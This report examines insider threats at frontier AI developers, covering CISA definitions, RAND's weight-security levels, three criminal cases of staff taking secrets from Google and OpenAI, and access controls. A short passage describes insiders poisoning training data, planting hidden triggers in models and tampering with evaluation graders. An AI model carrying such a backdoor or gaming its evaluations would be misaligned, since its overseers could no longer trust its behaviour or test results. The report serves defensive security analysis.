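# Insider threats at AI developers: access controls, monitoring and coercion

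## What an insider is and what AI companies have to protect

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. They keep much of what makes those systems work secret, but many of their staff need access to some of those secrets to do their jobs. An insider threat is the risk that one of these people uses that access in a way that harms the company, whether deliberately, carelessly, or because someone tricked or forced them. Banks, armies and hospitals have long faced this risk, and most of the terms used to describe it come from them. Unlike most employers, AI companies also have to protect a file that may be worth billions of dollars and fits on a few disks.

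In the United States the usual reference is the *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that advises government and business on security. CISA first issued the guide in 2020 and published a revised edition on 9 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. The guide and CISA's web page *Defining Insider Threats* define an insider broadly, as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or inside knowledge of an organisation's staff, buildings, information or computer systems. This includes employees, contractors, vendors, caretakers and repair staff. The inclusion of people who once had access matters a good deal for AI companies, because researchers keep their knowledge when they resign.

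### Four kinds of insider

CISA's 2026 guide covers malicious conduct, negligence and unintentional acts, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). For AI companies, it helps to group insiders by why they acted, as malicious, careless, deceived or coerced.

Malicious insiders mean to do harm or to profit from it. CISA lists their motives as personal gain and resentment over a missed promotion or bonus, or over a dismissal. Some act alone, while others work with an outsider, often a criminal who recruited them, which CISA calls a collusive threat.

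Careless insiders intend no harm. Some know the rule and ignore it, for instance by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door or by putting off a security update. Others make mistakes, such as sending a confidential file to a mistyped address. Carl Windsor, the security chief at Fortinet, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that most insider data loss is of this routine kind. The same article reports that CISA's acting director had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, under a temporary exception to the department's rules.

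Deceived insiders do what an attacker wants without knowing it. CISA's web page classifies clicking a link in a phishing email (a message that imitates a trusted sender) as an accident, like mistyping an address. The two seem different enough to separate, because a phishing attacker learns from each failure and tries again. AI has also made the imitation easier, and the 2026 guide has new material on AI-generated phishing and on deepfakes, which are fabricated audio or video of real people.

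Coerced insiders act knowingly but unwillingly, because someone has threatened or blackmailed them or put pressure on their family. CISA's web page has no heading for them, but *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda from RAND, the security company Irregular and others, warns that the background checks most technology companies use cannot identify people who are vulnerable to blackmail or coercion.

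The four kinds can look identical from the outside. An access log, the record of who opened or copied what, shows the same download whether the employee is selling the file, has misread a policy, believes the request came from the boss, or is afraid for a relative abroad. Rex Booth, who runs security at SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when somebody uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a hijacked account. The distinction matters because each kind would have been stopped by different measures. A severe penalty may deter a thief but do nothing for a person who has been fooled, and it may persuade a blackmail victim to stay silent.

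Booth and others would also count AI agents, programs that act on a company's systems with their own permissions, as insiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) treats misbehaving models and people with privileged access as separate problems. Separating them seems clearer, since a model can't be coerced through threats to its family and isn't bound by an employment contract.

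### What an insider can take or damage

The most valuable item is a model's weights, the file of numbers that the model learned in training. The research organisation RAND (2024), in a report on securing weights that much later work builds on, attributes their value to the development expense a thief avoids. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting the data and the accumulated improvements in method. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, and the computing power to run it. RAND put the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), and the thief might infer the architecture from the weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, adds that a thief can strip out the safety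 training, after which the developer has no say in who uses the model or for what.

Research methods and plans are harder to guard than model weights in that they are much smaller. An insider can memorise them, photograph a screen or be overheard discussing them in a restaurant. RAND notes that an engineer can memorise an architecture, and that many people need to know it, from researchers who look for improvements to engineers who make the model run faster. Thiergart considers these secrets harder to secure than weights and says they can be as short as a couple of lines of code. A rival could use them to speed up its own research or to plan better-informed sabotage. The best-known prosecution in the field, which ended in the conviction of a former Google engineer, concerned thousands of pages of AI trade secrets and no weights.

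The main danger to training code and training data is that somebody alters them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden flaws in AI models, describes how an employee with ordinary access can do this without having to break in, as an outsider would. The employee can slip corrupted examples into the training set, or plant a trigger, an input that later makes the finished model misbehave. The report also mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by changing code. The allegation comes from a Chinese news outlet cited by Reuters, and little else about the incident is public. Delaney and colleagues also list as targets the tests and automated graders that a company uses to judge its next model. They expect tampering with these to be difficult to detect, and it could carry over from one generation of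 models to the next.

Trade publications disagree about how much of this CISA's guide now covers. Security Today, which gives the more specific account, reports that the AI section covers insiders who poison training data, alter model parameters or expose information through unapproved AI tools. SecureWorld says the AI material covers only the manipulation and deception of employees. Either way, CISA wrote the guide for employers in general, and AI developers will have to work out most of the detail themselves.

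Finally, an insider can misuse an unreleased model. Companies run their best systems internally for weeks or months before release, if they release them at all. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for about six months. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, available internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it, and even then gave it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which companies keep for testing and which lack the safety filters in the public versions. Delaney and colleagues worry that an employee could use such a model for a cyberattack or weapons development. The added danger depends on how far the internal model is ahead of what anyone can already use, so the researchers want developers to measure that gap in controlled experiments and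 report it to regulators.

### Why these companies are hard to protect

Weights are difficult to protect partly because they are a single file, and copying it leaves the original in place. Research that CISA cites in the new guide puts the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days. That is bad enough for a leaked customer list, but the figure means little for weights, because even a response on the second day can't bring the copy back. Gekker and colleagues estimate that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes.

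The weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes, and RAND expects this to make unauthorised copying easier to notice than the theft of a document. But companies cannot keep the weights offline, because customers send the models requests at all hours. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected companies to move them back into data centres.

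A second difficulty is that many people need access. For weights, this may be partly habit. RAND argues that most uses do not require reading the whole file, so a company could have staff work with the weights through an interface that makes copying hard. Methods are harder to restrict, since nobody can improve a training method without knowing it. Governments deal with this through compartmentalisation, which means dividing secret work so that people on one project cannot see another. Thiergart believes that the extreme form common in US secret programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She gave no measurement of this loss, which is one of the main things a company would want to know before deciding how strictly to divide its work.

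Research culture, like convenience, encourages openness. Machine learning grew up in universities, where people publish their results, share code and discuss unfinished ideas with colleagues elsewhere, and many researchers brought those habits into industry. They also move between direct competitors, and California, where several of the leading companies have their headquarters, voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a rival. Departing researchers may take their general skills but not trade secrets, a rule that is hard to enforce because they carry both in memory. Thiergart also notes that a large share of technical staff are not US citizens and that some of them would be hard to replace. Companies therefore cannot simply copy the staffing rules of a defence laboratory.

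### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 RAND report introduced the scale that the field commonly uses, with five security levels from SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a system at that level can probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a paper on detecting the secret removal of weights, summarizes each definition in a sentence. Gekker and colleagues estimate how long AI companies would need to reach SL3, SL4 and SL5.

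| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop | Time to reach it, as estimated by Gekker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No estimate |
| SL2 | Most professionals who strike opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target | No estimate |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | About one year |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber organisations, such as those of major states | Two to three years |
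| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of these organisations | At least five years, with government support |

The scale is based on structured expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, only two of whom specialised in insider threats. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and had experts estimate how feasible each route to the weights would be for each class. The report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and explicitly excludes tampering and the confidentiality of architecture, data and source code. A company could therefore reach SL4 and still have its best training method stolen, for example by someone photographing a whiteboard.

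RAND's security levels place insiders at SL3, alongside crime syndicates. This fits an employee who acts alone out of greed or grievance. It fits much less well when a foreign intelligence service has recruited or is threatening the employee, because that person combines legitimate access with the resources of an SL4 or SL5 attacker. Delaney and colleagues report that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against such insiders. They quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which placed "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of the company's ASL-3 security standard. (ASL-3 belongs to Anthropic's own scale and is different from RAND's SL3.) The claim that SL3 stops insiders is therefore probably best read as covering most insiders who have no state backing.

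### Where companies stand

Companies do not state their security level in public, as Thiergart noted in May 2025, so the available estimates are the judgements of well-placed observers. She estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few very advanced ones might have started on parts of SL4, and that some remained far below. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written in 2026 after the release of Mythos Preview, puts the leading companies broadly at SL3. It credits Anthropic with some measures closer to SL4, including a rule that only approved programs may run.

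Gekker and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that companies could reach SL3 within about a year, which suggests they did not think every company had reached it. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and, as the paper discloses, could gain from its recommendations. Nobody in this group of sources places a leading company at SL4 overall. In 2026, the typical leading company seems to have defences that would stop a criminal gang and probably a lone employee, but no assurance that they would stop a determined state.

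The SL5 Task Force (*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026), which Thiergart helped found and which includes security engineers from the AI companies, wants the industry to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The five years forecast in Gekker and colleagues' paper would end in 2031 at the earliest. Some of the difference may be because the Task Force's date is a goal and the paper's is a forecast.

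The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of anyone stealing model weights. This does not rule out thefts that nobody noticed or that a company kept quiet. Leaks are a separate matter. RAND had already listed one, arguably two, in which a model among the best of its time permanently left its developer's control. The press reports it cites concern a Meta language model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

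*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several lapses at Anthropic that came to light in the spring of 2026. In March a badly configured publishing system revealed the existence of Mythos Preview early, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, on the day Anthropic announced the limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through access Anthropic had given a contractor. The essay describes the group gaining access to the model and does not mention any copying of its weights.

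## How insiders have taken information from AI companies

Three US criminal cases, two involving Google and one involving OpenAI, show in some detail how staff at AI companies have removed information, or allegedly removed it. Prosecutors have to name dates, files and devices, so the court papers are far more specific than anything the companies publish about their own security. No one in the three cases is accused of taking model weights. The material consists of chip designs, photographs of screens and recordings of meetings, which fits Thiergart's view that smaller secrets are harder to guard than weights.

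Only the first case has reached a verdict. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing trade secrets from Google, and he is appealing. The defendants in the other two cases are presumed innocent, and most of the public information about their conduct comes from prosecutors.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data-centre designs

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on the software that runs its AI data centres, particularly on the efficiency of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips widely used to train AI models. Google authorised him to read confidential material about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them, so he did not need to break in to see it.

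The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the first indictment in the case, lists the considerable protections Google had at the time. Google logged staff activity on its network and ran data-loss prevention software, which watches for confidential material leaving the company. Analysts and automated tools compared where an employee's badge was used with where that employee's account logged in. Google automatically reduced the network access of staff who travelled to China, Iran or North Korea. It also limited access to the documents at issue to staff whose work related to them.

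Ding's lawyers disputed that last point. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), they told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent. The argument mattered legally because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. The jury still convicted him. The two accounts may not conflict, since Google could have restricted the most sensitive documents and left many others open to most of the company.

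The secrets included designs for two generations of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs, chips that Google develops for machine learning), specifications for its GPU systems, and the software that distributes work among thousands of chips. In the 2024 indictment, the US Department of Justice alleged that Ding took more than 500 files, and in a second indictment, in February 2025, it raised the number to more than 1,000. The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, and prosecutors told the jury that 105 of the documents were trade secrets. The file counts include everything confidential that he uploaded, while the charges concerned only the trade secrets.

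The uploads began on 21 May 2022 and continued at intervals until the following spring. Ding copied text from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* (2024) explains that this got the material past the data-loss prevention software. The uploads still appeared in the company's network activity records.

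Ding was preparing to leave Google during the same months. About three weeks after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (then about $14,800) plus a bonus and shares. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for training large AI models. He did not tell Google about either company. It is unclear from the indictment whether anyone at Google noticed that he had spent five months in China, where Google's systems restricted access.

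Google's systems eventually detected an upload on 2 December 2023, when Ding sent more files to a second personal account. By 8 December a company investigator was questioning him. Ding said he wanted the files as proof of his work and had no intention of leaving. He then signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and destroyed every copy of Google's non-public information. He did not mention the earlier uploads. According to the trial evidence, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he must have done this after signing the statement. He had also bought a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

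A tip exposed the larger theft. The Wire China reports that on 29 December Google's security staff heard about Ding's activities in Beijing, where he had pitched Zhisuan to investors a month earlier. Google locked his laptop remotely, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Camera footage showed that another employee had scanned Ding's badge at the office entrance while he was in China, to make it look as if he was at work. The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January, the day before his flight.

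Google held evidence of the first uploads for about nineteen months before anyone looked at it. The alert about the December upload led to an interview and a signed promise, but apparently not to a review of what else he had sent out. If Google had searched his network history on 8 December instead of 29 December, it would presumably have found the same uploads.

On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts, seven of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage verdicts, ruling that prosecutors had not proved, as that offence requires, that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had relied partly on his application to a government talent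 programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China to match international computing power. The timing of that application seems to have mattered, because he applied in late 2023 and the judge asked what he knew or intended when he was taking the files, between May 2022 and April 2023.

Chhabria left the seven theft convictions in place and sentenced Ding on 1 September. His descriptions of the crime are hard to reconcile. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes him at sentencing on a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The first remark presumably concerned whether Ding was working with a government, and the second how severely to punish him.

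Chhabria sentenced Ding to twelve months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, with a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that he was the main carer for his eight-year-old son, that he might be removed from the United States, and that the publicity would be enough to deter others. The standard range for his offence was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and Chhabria went above it because he thought it did not reflect the seriousness of what Ding had done. The sentence is still short compared with the ten-year maximum on each count, and a company should probably not rely on the criminal law to deter others in Ding's position.

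MLex reported in October that Ding is appealing (*Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The same month, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

### The phone-chip engineers

The second Google case concerns processors for mobile devices. Google designs its own, called Tensor, for its Pixel phones. The case is less directly about AI than Ding's, but it involves an AI developer's internal security and a way of taking information that software on a company's network cannot detect.

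In February 2026 a federal grand jury indicted two sisters, Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* sets out the allegations. Both sisters worked at Google and later moved to another technology firm, which prosecutors call Company 3. Khosravi worked at a different firm, Company 2. All three allegedly used their jobs to obtain confidential documents, including trade secrets about processor security and cryptography.

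While at Google, Samaneh Ghandali allegedly sent hundreds of files to an outside messaging platform, in channels labeled with the three defendants' first names. Her sister allegedly sent files to the same channels. Prosecutors say copies spread from there to personal devices and to work computers at Company 2 and Company 3. If so, two other employers had Google's secrets on their computers, possibly without knowing it.

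Google's internal security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. She then signed a statement saying she had not shared confidential Google information with anyone outside the company. Prosecutors say the statement was false and allege that she and Khosravi then researched how to delete messages and how long a phone company keeps them, while still opening the Google files on their own devices.

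The couple also allegedly changed their method and, over several months, photographed hundreds of computer screens that displayed confidential information from Google and Company 2. Photographing a screen sends nothing across the employer's network, so software that monitors outgoing files cannot detect it. On the night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, Samaneh Ghandali allegedly took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen, which showed Company 2's trade secrets. Those pictures were opened in Iran on one of her personal devices. Cutting off her access at Google could not have prevented this, because the screen belonged to her husband's employer.

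In both Google cases, the company asked a suspected employee to sign a statement, and prosecutors say the employee lied. Prosecutors can later cite a false statement as an attempt at concealment, but asking for one does little to protect the information, because a person who has already stolen files gives up nothing by signing.

The charges are conspiracy to steal trade secrets, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction of justice. Obstruction carries up to twenty years in prison, and the other charges carry up to ten years per count. Prosecutors stressed that data had gone to Iran, but they did not charge economic espionage, and their announcement alleges no dealings with the Iranian government. The announcement came before any plea, so it does not include the defence's account.

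### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the OpenAI conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer and permanent resident of the United States, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Ding and the Ghandali sisters had access to confidential documents through their work, but prosecutors accuse Alfozan of using his presence in the building to reach something OpenAI had closed to him. He was not authorized to enter an executive conference room or join the meetings there, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). People in that room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

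Alfozan allegedly used OpenAI's own software to prepare. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the government's account, he repeatedly asked an internal productivity tool about building addresses and about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report that relays the *Financial Times*, names the tool as OpenAI's Codex and adds that he asked about meetings with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and with the Saudi communications ministry. After ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September 2026, he allegedly looked for internal messages about what had happened. An engineer might have innocent reasons for asking most of these questions individually, and an AI assistant that can search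 a company's calendars and messages makes it easy to ask many of them.

On or about 28 September, prosecutors say, Alfozan plugged a small audio recorder into a port on the back of the conference room's television. The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI staff found it on 30 September during a routine check, according to Antena 3. Security cameras had captured Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates. On 5 October, according to the complaint, he entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, he left a bag unattended in another room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

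A prosecutor told the court on 24 November that investigators later found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI. A filing from the previous day dates the OpenAI recordings to "throughout September 2026". The recorder behind the television had been there for only about two days when staff found it, so Alfozan had either placed a recorder before 28 September or recorded the meetings some other way. In both cases, OpenAI missed it for weeks. Prosecutors also say his phone contained photographs of at least one other concealed recorder and of electronic equipment in other OpenAI meeting rooms.

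The audio was on his personal computer, along with AI-generated transcripts of some files. *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he had apparently uploaded some recordings to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential document that seemed to set out terms for a partnership between OpenAI and another company. In the filings described in the press, prosecutors do not allege that he gave any of this to anyone else. OpenAI has said it found no proof that he took source code or customer data, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

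The evidence of a foreign connection in the case is mainly Alfozan's contacts. In a memorandum of 18 October, prosecutors described WhatsApp messages he exchanged with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, the last on 5 October. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that this person urged him to return to Saudi Arabia and join an AI initiative there, and that he agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares had vested. He had received a $2.2 million equity grant when he joined the company. Prosecutors also say he was in touch with the Saudi communications minister. These contacts do not prove that he was recording for anyone. Antena 3 describes him as OpenAI's only Saudi employee and a regular presence wherever Silicon Valley and the kingdom do business, so he might well have known ministers and royals anyway.

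Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers deny that he was stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. They say he has no special or covert ties to its government and has cooperated with investigators, including by giving them access to his phone. According to Antena 3, they describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. Even if true, this would not necessarily clear him of the charge, which concerns secret recording regardless of motive, but it would matter a good deal to his sentence and to whether he faces more serious charges.

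The defence also disputes the prosecutors' view that his travel plans were a sign he would flee. When he was arrested, he, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* (Metz and Mekelburg, 2026) reports his lawyers' explanation that he was about to start parental leave and that his wife could not legally stay in the country past that date. He had travelled to Saudi Arabia and back 20 times in five years. The Saudi officer who booked the flight on which his wife and child eventually left was her brother-in-law. The lawyers said the electronic devices that investigators found in the couple's home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box.

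Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October. He was concerned that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay the whole bond, which would have left Alfozan with little to lose by fleeing. On 24 November he released Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Alfozan is to put up half himself, and three long-standing friends guarantee the rest. He must wear a GPS ankle monitor, keep a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California. According to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, Tse said there was "no spy story" before the court for the moment. He was deciding whether an eavesdropping charge justified jail before trial, and his remark doesn't establish whether Alfozan is guilty or what investigators may yet find.

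Alfozan faces one count, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. The trial is set for 20 January 2027. The defence had earlier asked for a speedy trial but now plans to seek a delay.

### How prosecutors' account of Alfozan changed

The indictment of 27 October charged Alfozan only with intercepting conversations, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) points out, though officials had earlier made broader claims. When the government announced his arrest on 13 October, FBI director Kash Patel spoke of an attempt to capture talks about OpenAI's "super intelligence technology", and Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, spoke of people who seek to steal American technology. Five days later, Missakian's office told the court that Alfozan's conduct could endanger national security.

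In mid-November, according to The Times of Israel, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work on behalf of another state. Alfozan's lawyers cited this in a new request for his release. On 23 November the government answered that many of the OpenAI recordings involved discussion of "what may be trade secrets". At the hearing the next day, prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had certainly found evidence of trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer.

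These statements are easier to reconcile when the three offences are considered separately. Secretly recording a private conversation is a crime whatever its content. Theft of trade secrets, as set out in the counts against Ding, requires that the person intended the secret to benefit someone other than its owner and knew that this would injure the owner. Economic espionage also requires that the person intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Alfozan could have had trade-secret material on his computer without prosecutors being able to prove what he wanted it for, and that seems to be roughly the situation on the public evidence.

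Some of the change may reflect how long it takes to listen to hundreds of recordings. Prosecutors complained that the defence "appears to presume, without support, that the government's investigation is complete", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). They were also trying to keep Alfozan in jail at the time, so they had reason to present each new find in the strongest terms.

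The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, had acquitted Ding of espionage three months earlier, so prosecutors know what kind of proof he expects. In November he questioned whether Alfozan should remain in custody without evidence for a more serious charge, and worried that the defence was not receiving all the material it should. Prosecutors may still add to the single count. In Ding's case they added espionage charges eleven months after the first indictment, but those charges failed for lack of evidence about his intentions.

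### Which controls caught what

The table compares the three cases across the four stages that a company's own controls could have affected. The entries for the second and third cases are based on allegations.

| Stage | Ding | Ghandali sisters and Khosravi | Alfozan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Missed: limits by job role let him read the files | Missed: their jobs gave them the documents | Missed: he had no right to enter the room but got in |
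| Collection | Missed: copying text into notes raised no alarm | Missed: the couple photographed screens for months | Missed: his questions about rooms and meetings did not lead staff to the recorder |
| Removal | Missed for nearly a year, then caught on an upload in December 2023 | Caught by August 2023, after hundreds of files had left Google | Partly caught: staff found one recorder, but earlier recordings had already left |
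| Follow-up | Missed at first: Google obtained a signed statement, and a tip exposed the rest three weeks later | Partly effective: Google cut off access, but copies remained on personal devices | Caught: cameras and a search of a bag pointed to him within days |

No control stopped any of these people before some information had left the company. Automated monitoring worked twice, both times on file transfers at Google. At OpenAI, people did most of the detecting, by looking behind a television and opening an abandoned bag. Following up an alert mattered about as much as raising one. Google's alert about Ding was correct, but he kept his access to the company's network for three more weeks.

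The table cannot be used to calculate any control's success rate, because it omits attempts that a control stopped early. If data-loss software blocks someone's first upload and the company quietly dismisses that person, there is no indictment or trial. The table also omits people whom the safeguards deterred.

### Why known cases cannot show how common insiders are

Dividing the five defendants by the many thousands of people who have worked at Google and OpenAI would not give a reliable rate of theft. A theft becomes a public criminal case only if someone notices it, the company reports it and prosecutors decide to charge it, and nobody knows how often all three happen. The three cases imply about six thefts if half of all thefts reach court, and about three hundred if one in a hundred does. Both figures are consistent with the court records.

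Insiders who get caught are probably greedier or more careless than those who do not. Ding uploaded files in bulk from a company laptop and then advertised his expertise on stage at a conference in Beijing. If he had skipped the conference, Google might never have connected him with the earlier uploads. Someone who memorised a training method, or took only one document, would have left much less evidence. Defences that companies design around the insiders who were caught may therefore work badly against the others.

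Prosecutors' priorities also affect which cases are in the sample. The FBI ranks the protection of American AI among its highest counterintelligence priorities, which directs effort towards suspects with foreign links. A US citizen who took the same files to a rival in California might face only a civil lawsuit, or no legal action. Google's systems treated travel to China and Iran as a warning sign, so its investigators were more likely to notice staff who went there. All five defendants have ties to China, Iran or Saudi Arabia, but it is impossible to tell from the cases alone how much of this pattern reflects who steals rather than where companies and the FBI look.

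The three cases show that particular weaknesses existed at particular times. For example, an engineer could move hundreds of confidential files out of Google for almost a year. The cases don't show that AI companies have many undiscovered thieves, because very few thieves and a good detection rate would produce the same three cases. A company that wants to know how often its controls fail would learn more by staging thefts itself, because it would then know how many attempts there were.

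## Limiting who can reach what

Google had given Linwei Ding access to the files he copied, and the simplest protection against an employee in his position is to grant less access. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the standard version of this idea, which they called least privilege, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, and they compared the rule to the military practice of need-to-know. They wanted it to limit the damage from accidents and errors as well as attacks, so it helps against every kind of insider, including careless or frightened employees, who cannot leak files they cannot open.

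Hardly anyone in the industry disputes that people should have only the access their jobs require. *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which several leading AI developers belong, recommends this limit for both staff and software. Deciding how little access is enough is harder, because a company can define jobs so broadly that almost everyone's job requires access to almost everything.

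### Roles, requests and expiry dates

Most companies start by setting permissions by role, so a new engineer gets one standard set and a new recruiter gets another. RAND places this at SL1, its lowest security level, and expects only a few roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT. Roles are easy to manage because nobody has to consider each person separately, but for the same reason they tend to give people more access than they need. If Ding's lawyers were right that more than 160,000 people could open many of the documents he copied, then working at Google was enough to get access to those documents.

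A company can require people to request access to more sensitive material. An engineer who wants a dataset gives a reason, and the team responsible for the data, usually called its owner, decides. The engineer's own manager is a worse judge, because the manager wants the work done and may not know how sensitive the data is. Owners may refuse too often, because they gain nothing by saying yes. They also need a reliable way to mark what is sensitive, which is why the Forum's brief recommends labels and why Ding's lawyers attacked Google's labels.

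Approved access should expire automatically, because people ask for access when they need it and rarely remember to give it back. Otherwise an engineer who changes teams three times can end up with four teams' permissions. RAND's SL3 rules for model weights prohibit persistent access and require periodic renewal. The Forum likewise advises against static credentials, meaning passwords or digital keys that work until someone cancels them.

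Companies can also look for permissions that nobody uses. At SL2, RAND expects the security team to track which people, devices and programs can reach which resources, and to remove unnecessary permissions frequently. The access log makes this fairly easy, since a permission with no entries for months is probably not needed. Removing unused permissions is one of the few controls that hardly slow work, although a company has to make exceptions for permissions that people hold for emergencies.

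Compartmentalisation also limits what colleagues may tell each other. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted a system known internally as tenting, in which only selected staff knew about a sensitive project. While the company was developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, employees had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office.

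Tents, or research compartments, limit what any one engineer can give away, but somebody has to know about all the projects in order to choose between them. The executives whose conference room Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly bugged presumably have that knowledge. A company that compartmentalizes its research therefore needs to protect its senior meetings more carefully than before, because a spy can learn less elsewhere in the company.

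### Why the number of people matters

Suppose that each person with access to a secret has a chance *q* of becoming a danger to it in a given year, whether through greed, blackmail or a stolen password. One person gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *q*. If each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, all *n* people get through safely with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance that at least one does not is therefore

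1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* at 0.1%, the result is about 63% for 1,000 people and 5% for 50. The 0.1% is invented for illustration, and nobody knows the true figure. The table also uses values ten times lower and ten times higher. The three smaller groups match limits RAND recommends for different kinds of access to weights.

| People with access | Yearly risk per person 0.01% | Yearly risk per person 0.1% | Yearly risk per person 1% |
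|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

Shorter lists help whatever the value of *q*. When *q* is small, halving the list roughly halves the risk. When *q* is large, a short list is not enough, and a company would also have to reduce the risk each person poses. The risk also grows over time. Fifty people at 0.1% a year each create a 5% risk over one year and a 22% risk over five.

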